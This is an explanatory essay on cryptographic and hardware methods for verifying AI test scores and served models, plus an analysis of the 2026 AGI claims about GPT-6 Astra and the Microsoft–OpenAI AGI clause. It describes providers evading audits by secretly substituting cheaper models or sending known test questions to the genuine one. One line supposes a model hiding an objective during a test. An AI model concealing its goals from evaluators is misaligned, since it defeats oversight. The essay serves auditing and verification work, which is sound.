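A buyer may want to know whether a published test score came from the stated model and test, and whether the company now sells that same model. In the Llama 4 leaderboard episode, people could download only a different version from the one that received the rating. An auditor can investigate this, but readers then have to trust the auditor. Cryptography and special hardware can replace some of that trust, and the highest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose depends on them.

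### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. People can therefore commit to a file by publishing its hash first and the file later. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed in between.

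Suppose a tester has written 200 secret questions. Before the test, she adds a salt (a long random number) to the file and publishes the hash of the result. The developer publishes the hash of its model's weights. After the test, she releases the questions and the salt. Her hash won't match if she replaced some easy questions with hard ones after seeing the model's answers, and the developer's won't match if it later gives an auditor different weights.

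The salt prevents anyone from guessing the answer key from its hash. A key for ten true-or-false questions has only 1,024 possible versions, so without a salt anyone could hash them all and find the one that matches.

The Ramanujan Machine project posts the SHA-256 hash of each submission to its mathematics challenge, along with the time it arrived. This can establish who submitted first without revealing the proof.

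A tester could still cheat by publishing hashes of ten different tests and later revealing only the one with the result she wanted, so she also has to say in advance which hash counts. A bigger limitation is that the hash of the weights commits the developer to a file but doesn't show that this file produced the score or that it is the one customers are using.

### Trusted execution environments

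A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a processor. It encrypts its memory so that even the owner of the computer shouldn't be able to read or change what is inside. The chip also contains a secret key, which it uses to sign an attestation, a statement of what software the enclave loaded.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to test a model when the developer won't reveal the weights and the tester won't reveal the questions:

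1. The enclave loads software that anyone can inspect and creates a pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a statement containing the software's hash and the public key.
2. The developer and the tester check this statement. They then encrypt the weights and the test so that only the enclave can read them.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall result.
4. The chip signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test, and the enclave posts it to a public log.
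5. When a customer uses the model, another enclave confirms that the model's hash matches the log. It returns each answer with a signed statement linking the answer to the tested model and its score.

The last step covers the product on sale, provided that the company serves customers from enclaves and somebody checks the statements.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Their enclave couldn't use a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models, and had little memory, so they had to store each parameter in four bits. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the same model on a GPU, and each token cost about 48 times as much. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU and the uncompressed one 58.9%, so one model's score can't be substituted for the other's, even though an enclave can attest that one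 is a compressed copy of the other.

Newer hardware removes most of the slowdown. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that sealed operation on Nvidia's H100 GPUs reduced the amount of text processed per second by 4% to 8%. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a loss of 1% to 3% on the newer B200, but a loss of 30% to 40% with standard software that had not been adjusted for sealed operation.

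Users of an enclave have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from several manufacturers. An attacker would then have to break all of the chips to fake matching results, but could still steal the weights or the test questions by breaking any one of them.

### Spot checks inside an enclave

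Some jobs are too big to run in an enclave. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model (train it further) on the customer's own data. The company could skip some of the training and still charge the full price.

In a system called AFTUNE, the company divides the training job into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. It saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends the customer hashes of them. After training, the customer picks some blocks and an enclave recomputes them. The company can't know beforehand which blocks she will pick, and if it changes its records afterwards, they won't match the hashes. If it faked 100 of 1,000 blocks and she checks ten at random, she has a 65% chance of finding at least one fake (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

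On models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, keeping these records added between 11% and 36% to the training time. A similar scheme for answering users' requests added between 4% and 15%. If a company skipped a quarter of the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks would catch it 87% of the time. Small changes are much harder to catch. If someone altered a tenth of the parameters at a single step, checking half the blocks would reveal it only 50% to 75% of the time, depending on block size.

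Rounding is also a problem because it can give two processors slightly different results from the same calculation, so the enclave has to accept small differences. When Jin and colleagues ran models in a common 16-bit number format, the rounding differences were large enough to hide deliberate tampering that changed the model's answer. They recommend at least 32-bit numbers for checking answers, but many commercial services use 16 bits or fewer to save money.

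### Zero-knowledge proofs

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a committed model produced a given output. The proof doesn't reveal the weights or require special hardware. The developer writes the calculation as a huge table of whole numbers with rules connecting them. For example, to show that 17 divided by 5 rounds down to 3, the developer includes the remainder 2 in the table, and the rules require that 17 = 5 × 3 + 2 and that the remainder is at least 0 and less than 5.

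The developer then encodes the table as polynomials and commits to them. If the calculation breaks a rule, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so a check at one random point out of *q* misses the difference with a probability of at most *d*/*q*. With a degree of one billion and 10⁷⁰ possible points, that probability is at most one in 10⁶¹. Random numbers mixed into the proof keep the check from revealing anything about the weights.

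*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended this method from a model's outputs to its training. The developer proves that it trained the committed model on a committed dataset, then proves that its answers to auditors' questions about either one are correct. For a small image classifier, proving one training step on one image took between 47 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Checking the proof took a hundredth of a second. An audit of whether any of 1,020 training images resembled a copyright holder's work cost $108. The method reveals the model's architecture, though not its weights, and it can't detect tampering that occurred before the developer committed to the data.

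Language models need far more computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. Newer systems are much faster, according to a comparison in *Sable* (2026), which presents one of them. The figures in the last column are rough because they apply each system's rate to 1,024 tokens.

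| System | Model | Time per parameter and token, in trillionths of a second | Hides the weights | Time for 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 30.2 | Yes | 7 minutes |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.48 to 0.75 | No | 16 to 25 seconds |
| FlashProve, from Anthropic | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | 0.56 (counting only the parameters used) | Yes | 10 seconds |

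Part of the improvement comes from faster chips. Even so, proofs have gone in two years from 13 billion parameters to about 400 billion.

Cryptographic proofs still take too long to generate for every answer. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, cites a FlashProve proving time 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary service takes to read the same prompt. Song also objects that FlashProve and similar systems prove the output of a copy of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. The real service rounds differently, so its answers can differ from the copy's, and an honest company may be unable to prove an answer it gave.

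Song instead proposes proving random samples of the calculation that the service actually ran. With the default settings, a company could get nearly half of the calculation wrong and still pass. The check would catch a company that sent the whole request to a cheaper model, but could miss one that replaced 49% of the tokens. Lowering the tolerated error from nearly half to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song's prototype took 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

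*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which nobody wants to trust a chip manufacturer, and enclaves or sampling for services that handle constant traffic. That advice still fits the resources these proofs require. A developer could generate proofs for a 500-question test once, but probably not for every customer's conversation.

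### Testing an online service from outside

All of these methods need the company's cooperation. Without it, a customer can only send questions and study the answers. Companies have a reason to cheat, because smaller models and quantized models, which store each parameter in fewer bits, cost less to run.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to detect when a company serves a different model from the one it advertises. Asking the model its name doesn't work well, because the company can instruct it to give another. Software trained to recognise a model's writing style does better. In earlier research, it could tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time, and large and small models of the same family about 80% of the time. But when Cai and colleagues used it to distinguish four models from their quantized copies, it was right about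 half the time, no better than guessing.

The researchers also tried a statistical test that compares many answers from the service with answers from the genuine model. For smaller models, it detected a quantized copy less than 20% of the time. The detection rate was usually about 5%, the same as the rate at which the test would wrongly accuse an honest company. A company can make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model, or by recognising well-known test questions and sending those to the genuine one.

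Newer tests are better at detecting model substitution. *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. Across 16 commercial services, it caught all 155 substitutions and falsely flagged none of the 16 controls. With only 16 controls, though, a test with a 17% false-alarm rate would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

Partial substitution is still hard to detect. If a company swaps the model for 10% of requests, an auditor who sends 200 questions gets only about 20 answers from the substitute. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports detecting this 33% to 100% of the time across four setups with Qwen and Gemma models. The highest false-alarm rate for any honest service was 6.9%.

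*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of 17 unofficial resellers of well-known models, notes that a positive result from this kind of test can't establish whether the substitute is quantized, fine-tuned or another version. These tests also need genuine answers for comparison. An auditor can compare a reseller with the official service, but to check the official service itself, she needs answers saved from the version originally tested. Even if the answers now differ, the developer may have openly updated the model.

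### Proofs about training data

Buyers and regulators may also want to know what data a model learned from, for example to rule out contamination. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud ask the developer to hand over its data, its code and the copies of the weights that it saved during training. The verifier then looks for a pattern in how well the model predicts each passage. For a passage *d* and a saved set of weights *W*, they define

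*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on unseen passages) − (loss on *d*)

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. *M* tends to jump just after the model trains on a passage, then slowly falls as the model forgets. If the developer says the model saw a passage between the fifth and sixth saved copies but *M* doesn't rise there, the record may be false. The verifier can also repeat a few short stretches of training. The developer has to fix the starting weights and the order of the data in advance, which makes it harder to invent a false history that leads to the same model.

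These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training. They worked on GPT-2 and on models with up to a billion parameters, but Choi and colleagues don't claim that the checks would stop every possible form of cheating. The verifier also has to see the developer's data and weights.

The checks are poorly suited to finding leaked test questions. Choi and colleagues accept that any efficient check will almost certainly miss a record that is wrong about only a few items. A benchmark of 500 questions with 1,000 tokens each would be one part in 20 million of a 10-trillion-token training set. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' method can cover every item, but their copyright audit cost ten cents per image, and at that rate checking a billion documents would cost $100 million.

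Other methods also require compromises. *PoTS* (2025) lets an auditor check training while it is under way, but checking every step would take a third as long as the training itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) produces zero-knowledge proofs of training for models with up to 13 billion parameters, taking about 131 seconds for a sample of 512 tokens. At that rate, proving a run of 10 trillion tokens would take about 80,000 years on one machine, so the method is practical only for spot checks. In October 2026, *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) concluded that no existing approach was both reliable and efficient enough for the most advanced models.

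### Why governments want these checks

Rival governments usually can't settle a dispute over a false claim in court, as companies often can. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists who advise the Secretary-General, warns that competition over advanced AI could become an arms race. If governments could verify each other's claims, they could detect violations of an agreement and show that they were complying themselves. But letting in foreign inspectors may expose a government's military or commercial secrets, so the board is interested in methods that confirm a claim and reveal little else.

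In one option in the brief, a developer and an evaluator agree on test code that both can read, then run it in an enclave on the developer's secret model and the evaluator's secret questions. Each would learn only the result. The board cautions that this probably wouldn't be secure against every government. A government can take a chip apart in its own laboratory, which few ordinary customers could.

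The board considers computing power one of the most promising things to verify. Training an advanced model takes large data centres, which are hard to hide, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors could show how intensively a data centre is working, though not what it is computing. Experts' estimates for building checks into the chips ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to totally impossible.

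*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes more optimistically that countries could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some of them with existing hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists claims that the two countries might want to check, including that the model in use is the one that passed certain tests. Amodo builds verification tools and so benefits from demand for them, but a buyer of an AI system would also want to check that last claim.

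### Procedure and ability

An enclave can correctly attest that a model scored 90% on a test even when the score is misleading. The answer key may contain errors, as MMLU's does, the questions may have leaked before training, or the test may cover only a small part of the ability it is named for. Lean has a similar limit, since it can confirm a proof but not that somebody translated the problem into Lean correctly.

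The attestation also covers only what the enclave measured. If it measured only the weights, the company could change the instructions, memory settings or tools and get a very different score from the same model, as happened with GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A hash of the whole system, including the harness, would solve this, but it would change with every small update.

A zero-knowledge proof can confirm that the committed weights produced a given answer, even when the computation involves billions of multiplications. It doesn't show whether the model reached that answer by reasoning, memorization or a shortcut.

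Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if outsiders can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion people draw from it. Cryptography and enclaves can help with the first problem but not the second. If a model hid an objective during a test, the enclave would still correctly attest to its answers.

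## Claims of artificial general intelligence

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". AGI roughly means human-level ability across the whole range of cognitive tasks, so few capability claims are broader. Neither man named a test that Astra had passed or could have failed.

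### What Huang and Brockman said

Fortune (2026) reports that Huang said Astra was trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, after deleting a post that put the number at 300,000. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that another 400,000 were on the way. Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He does, because Nvidia sells the chips. His declaration therefore adds little to the evidence for AGI, though it could still be correct.

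Huang had declared AGI once before. Fortune (2026) reported that the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him in March how soon an AI could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion. Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI", and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. If he was right in March, AGI can't have arrived with Astra in September. He may have adopted a stricter standard by then, but he didn't state one.

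Brockman was more cautious. He told reporters that the arrival of AGI "might be about this model", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said he expected one of three models to cross most people's threshold for AGI: the previous model, Astra or the next one. No test of Astra could refute that prediction, because if Astra failed, the next model might still succeed.

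Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a consultancy's blog post). Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on launch day, had called the model impressive and singled out its ability to build working models of unfamiliar games. He considers the key question to be how robust this ability is. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complained that enthusiasts had received early access and sceptics hadn't.

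In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the general version of this objection, that people confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility. The objection is sound, since a high score on a set of games doesn't show that a system can run a hospital ward. But the objection isn't evidence that Astra lacks this flexibility, and on launch day Marcus was predicting failures rather than reporting them.

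Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, made a prediction that is easier to test. He told Information Age he would "eat [his] hat" if nobody found trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

### Astra and the tests that researchers had proposed

The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on the subject, responded a week after the launch with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper starts from the premise that no test for AGI is generally accepted. It compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, when Alan Turing described his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

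Proposed tests for AGI differ widely. In the coffee test, a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. In the employment test, it has to do the jobs that people are paid to do. In the Lovelace test, it has to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built the machine. A system with no body fails the coffee test however well it reasons, so whether it counts as AGI depends partly on whether the definition includes physical skills.

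For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the AGI Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. A newer model can probably do most of what its predecessors could, but nobody had checked this assumption on Astra. The Society concludes that Astra's published scores provide evidence on several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, and that others remain untested.

Those scores are also uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. Without human scores on the same tasks, the lower numbers don't show how far the model is from general intelligence, because 57.9% could be far above or well below what most people would manage.

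Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. This is good evidence that Astra can formalise a difficult proof, but not that it could have found one. A company could have separate capable systems for proving theorems, driving cars and writing novels without having a general one.

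Astra scored 99.9% in one harness on an ARC Prize Foundation benchmark with "AGI" in its name. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra an AGI. The benchmark's games have a narrow format, fixed rules with no element of chance, and definite goals, while real problems are often open-ended. ARC Prize had already said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

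ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should solve the games in the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. People who accept that view can count this lower score against the AGI claim. Others will object that the standard harness discards the model's reasoning after every move, which would be a strange way to test a person's intelligence.

### Six ways to make the claim testable

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Its meaning has since drifted, and the researchers Musser interviewed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* disagree about whether it is already here. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived years ago, because he separates generality from skill. In his view, the first large language models were general even though they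 were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than a person reads, while today's models need most of the internet. The two could therefore disagree about whether Astra is an AGI even if they agreed on everything it can do.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). To test whether a system meets this definition, an evaluator has to list the work, decide whether to weight it by wages or by hours, measure how well people do it, and count how often the system needs help.

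The charter's definition doesn't say whether physical work counts. If it does, and jobs that need a body made up 40% of the value of all work, a system without one would have to outperform people at more than five-sixths of the rest to pass half of the total. But the definition is lenient about weaknesses, since a system could qualify by excelling at 60% of the work even if it were hopeless at everything else. The Next Web gives a different OpenAI definition, systems that are generally smarter than humans, which is even harder to test.

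ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This follows from Chollet's argument that intelligence is efficiency in learning. Whether a system is as efficient as a human depends on what is counted. Astra beat the human baseline on number of actions in its better harness, but it was more expensive than the human testers. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize also calculates that the energy a tester's brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent at electricity prices.

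*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built over decades by studying which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

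GPT-5's total score of 57% depends on how the ten abilities are weighted, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to reward breadth. If memory storage were worth 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. With equal weights, a system with full marks in every ability except memory storage, and none in that, would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI even though the system couldn't retain what it learned from one day to the next. The ten separate scores are therefore more informative than the total.

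The theory also describes how abilities vary among people. Repeating a list of digits is a reasonable test of a person's working memory, partly because people who do it well tend to do other memory tasks well. That pattern may not hold for a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by testing many narrow abilities under each heading. They specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can carry out the assessment, but two assessors may choose different questions and reach different scores.

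Google DeepMind's proposal, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, has ten faculties too, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking). It adds a procedure:

1. Test the system on held-out tasks for each faculty, with an independent party checking both the tasks and the results.
2. Give a large sample of people the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
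3. For each faculty, report the percentage of people the system outperforms.

The result is a profile across ten faculties, and Burnell and colleagues don't say which profile would amount to AGI. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile on all ten, they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. Some of the tests their framework needs didn't exist when they published it. They found large gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many good tests of other faculties were public and open to contamination. The team was building new held-out tests with academics. Google competes with OpenAI, which is a good reason to insist on the independent check in step 1.

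Marcus's preferred test is a bet. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, whose auditing work is discussed above, agreed on ten tasks, ranging from following the plot of an unfamiliar film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery. The AGI Society reports that the two men count success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. On the day Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten. That may soon have changed, because one task is to turn ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can check, and Astra did this with the Navier–Stokes proof. But the bet requires an AI to do this with arbitrary proofs, and one success doesn't establish that ability.

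Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* and then turned the debate to the bet. Forrester also objects that several of the bet's tasks look more like superintelligence. That objection is fair, because hardly any human could make a Nobel-calibre discovery. But the bet is older than the definition, and Marcus named its tasks well before anyone had seen Astra.

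The last approach is meant only to rule out AGI, not to prove it. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) sets twelve requirements and a test for each. The system receives a stream of ten-bit patterns with no stated meaning and has to learn to predict the next pattern. A system that fails any requirement isn't an AGI, but one that passes all twelve may not be either, because the tests are public and an engineer could build a program to pass them.

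This works only if every requirement is necessary for general intelligence. The first is that a system starts with no knowledge of its environment, and the second is that the same input always changes it in the same way. A language model trained on much of the web seems to break the first. Someone who thinks Astra is generally intelligent would conclude that this requirement is wrong, and Šprogar supports the requirement mainly by analogy with brains. Only an intelligent system that fails one of the requirements would refute his hypothesis. He says that an unintelligent system meeting all twelve would refute it, but that would show only that the requirements aren't sufficient, which he already accepts.

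| Standard | People it compares the system with | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans", with no further detail | Failing to outperform people, or depending on their help, in half or more of economically valuable work |
| ARC Prize | Anyone who can learn the skill in question | Any skill that people can learn and the system can't, or learns less efficiently |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Any score below 100% |
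| Burnell and colleagues | A representative sample of adults who finished secondary school | No formal pass mark, but a score below the human median on any faculty is a significant weakness |
| Marcus and Brundage's bet | Varies by task, up to Nobel prizewinners | Failing three or more of the ten tasks |
| Šprogar | None | Failing any of the twelve requirements |

### Which people, and under what conditions

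"Human-level" can mean the level of an average adult, a professional, the world's best expert, or all of humanity together. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the last meaning because no individual has everyone's combined skills. Burnell and colleagues leave out people without a secondary education because many real tasks depend on what people learn at school.

The human median can be a surprisingly high standard when a system must exceed it on every faculty. If Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (0.5¹⁰) would score above the median on all of them. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the actual share must be higher, but it would still be well below half. A system that scored just above the median on all ten would have fewer weak spots than most people, though it might not be outstanding at anything.

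Payment can change what a human baseline measures. ARC Prize paid its testers for attending and for each game they completed, but not for saving moves, so they had little reason to think before each click and good reason to finish quickly. Some of Astra's advantage in number of actions may therefore come from testers trying to save time rather than moves. Repeating the test with a bonus for using few moves would show how much of the advantage this explains.

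The choice of tools can also determine the result. In one harness, Astra could run code and wrote programs to plan its route through a maze-like game and predict the guards' movements. The human testers had no code interpreter, or even a scratch pad. Burnell and colleagues want people and systems to have the same tools, but they also want to test each system as a whole, including any tools its developer built in. They acknowledge the awkward consequence, which is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

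A tester can avoid this problem by deciding what the claim is about. The charter's definition concerns economically valuable work, which people do with software, so the fair comparison is between the full system and a professional with her usual software. For a claim about learning, it makes more sense to test both without tools.

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, meaning they complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and METR finds that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Models also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

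This is strong evidence of rapid progress, but most people wouldn't say a model can do a job if it succeeds only half the time. If, for illustration, the odds of success were inversely proportional to the length of the task, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. The horizon also depends on whose time METR measures. A programmer who wrote the code may take one hour to fix a problem that takes a skilled newcomer five, so the same success could count as a one-hour or a five-hour task.

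Most of METR's tasks involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, where Marcus expects models to be strongest. METR says that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. A long time horizon on software tasks is still weak evidence of ability in nursing or negotiating.

Some comparisons use a much tougher baseline than the average person. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn measured how well Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Compared with the best attempt at each task from a pool of 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently.

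The best expert attempt is hard to beat. If skill follows a bell curve and all 24 experts try a task, the best will on average be about 1.95 standard deviations above the typical expert, compared with about 0.85 if only three try it. The eight best attempts may also have come from eight different people, in which case no single expert did that well overall. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that the model chooses experiments more efficiently than a typical recruited expert. But it covers one skill in one field, and the margin might change with a different measure, such as the total cost of running the model.

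### What a finite test can show about generality

As shown earlier, a perfect score on 100 randomly drawn tasks still allows a failure rate of up to about 3% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 tasks without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. The limit applies only to the range of tasks the tester drew from, so a perfect score on 3,000 programming tasks puts no limit on how often the system fails at other kinds of tasks, such as looking after a toddler.

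Random sampling can also miss an entire type of task. If a type makes up 1% of the range, a sample of 100 tasks has a 37% chance of not including it (0.99¹⁰⁰), so a system that always fails at it could still get a perfect score. A more careful tester would divide the range into types and sample each one. With 50 types, it would take 5,000 tasks without a failure to put an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate for each type. This method also requires a list of types, and nobody has one that covers everything people can do.

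An AGI does not have to be perfect, since people fail too, even on the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. One fair counterexample, such as the one Walsh expects somebody to find, would refute a claim that Astra can do everything a person can. Checking a claim that it fails no more often than people requires failure rates for both.

Such differences are hard to measure when both rates are low. Suppose the system fails 3% of the time and people fail 5%. If each attempts a separate random sample of tasks, each sample needs about 770 tasks for the two-point difference to be as large as its margin of error. With 100 tasks each, people could easily have the lower failure rate by chance.

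Tests that require success on every faculty have the opposite problem, because they can fail a system that deserves to pass. Suppose a system is above the human median on all ten faculties, but each measurement has a 10% chance of wrongly placing it below the median. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong result is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Burnell and colleagues sensibly ask for a margin of uncertainty around each score.

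Claims about high percentiles also require large samples of people. If a system outscores everyone in a random sample of 100, up to about 3% of the population could still be better. To support the claim that it beats 99% of people at a task, it would have to outscore everyone in a random sample of about 300.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

For several years, a lot of money depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. When Microsoft first invested, in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercialising them. Under the resulting agreement, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison points out that such a contract needs something more concrete than the charter's definition.

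In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to documents that OpenAI gave investors, it would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total.

Profit is a poor measure of intelligence, although accountants can measure it, which makes this definition look precise. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow system that places advertisements, and a generally intelligent system might earn nothing if rivals sold equally good ones for less. The reported wording also refers to the ability to generate the profits, so the two companies could have argued about a forecast long before anyone earned the money.

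In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 either way.

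OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to resist. Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI reduced this conflict only a little, since the stake would gain roughly 27 cents for each dollar of shared revenue that Microsoft lost.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out that the announcement gave no clear definition of AGI, no criteria for the panel, no names and no public standards. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process hadn't changed. On 27 April they announced new terms under which the revenue share runs through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Payments now depend on dates, which both companies can check without agreeing on a definition of AGI.

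The clause had been gone for four months when Brockman said "I think we're there" in September. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have cost Microsoft money and brought in the panel. His remark had neither effect. Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that when reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger.

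To rule on Astra, a panel would have needed a definition that both companies had accepted before they saw the results, including what would count as failure. If they had chosen the charter's definition, the contract would also have had to specify the occupations, their weights, whether physical work counted, and how much human help was allowed. The panel would have had to judge one named system in a stated harness, so that OpenAI couldn't combine Astra's results with those of a stronger internal model.

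The panel would also have needed its own evidence. OpenAI's published scores were never meant to cover most economically valuable work, and few came with a matching human baseline. The panel could have commissioned held-out tasks across many occupations and paid professionals to do them with their usual tools. At $85 an hour, the average that Mercor pays its experts, having five people do each of 5,000 one-hour tasks would cost about $2.1 million, before the cost of writing and grading the tasks. That is a small sum compared with Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, which was worth about $135 billion. The panel would also have needed logs and training records to check for hidden human help, contamination and heavy training on similar tasks.

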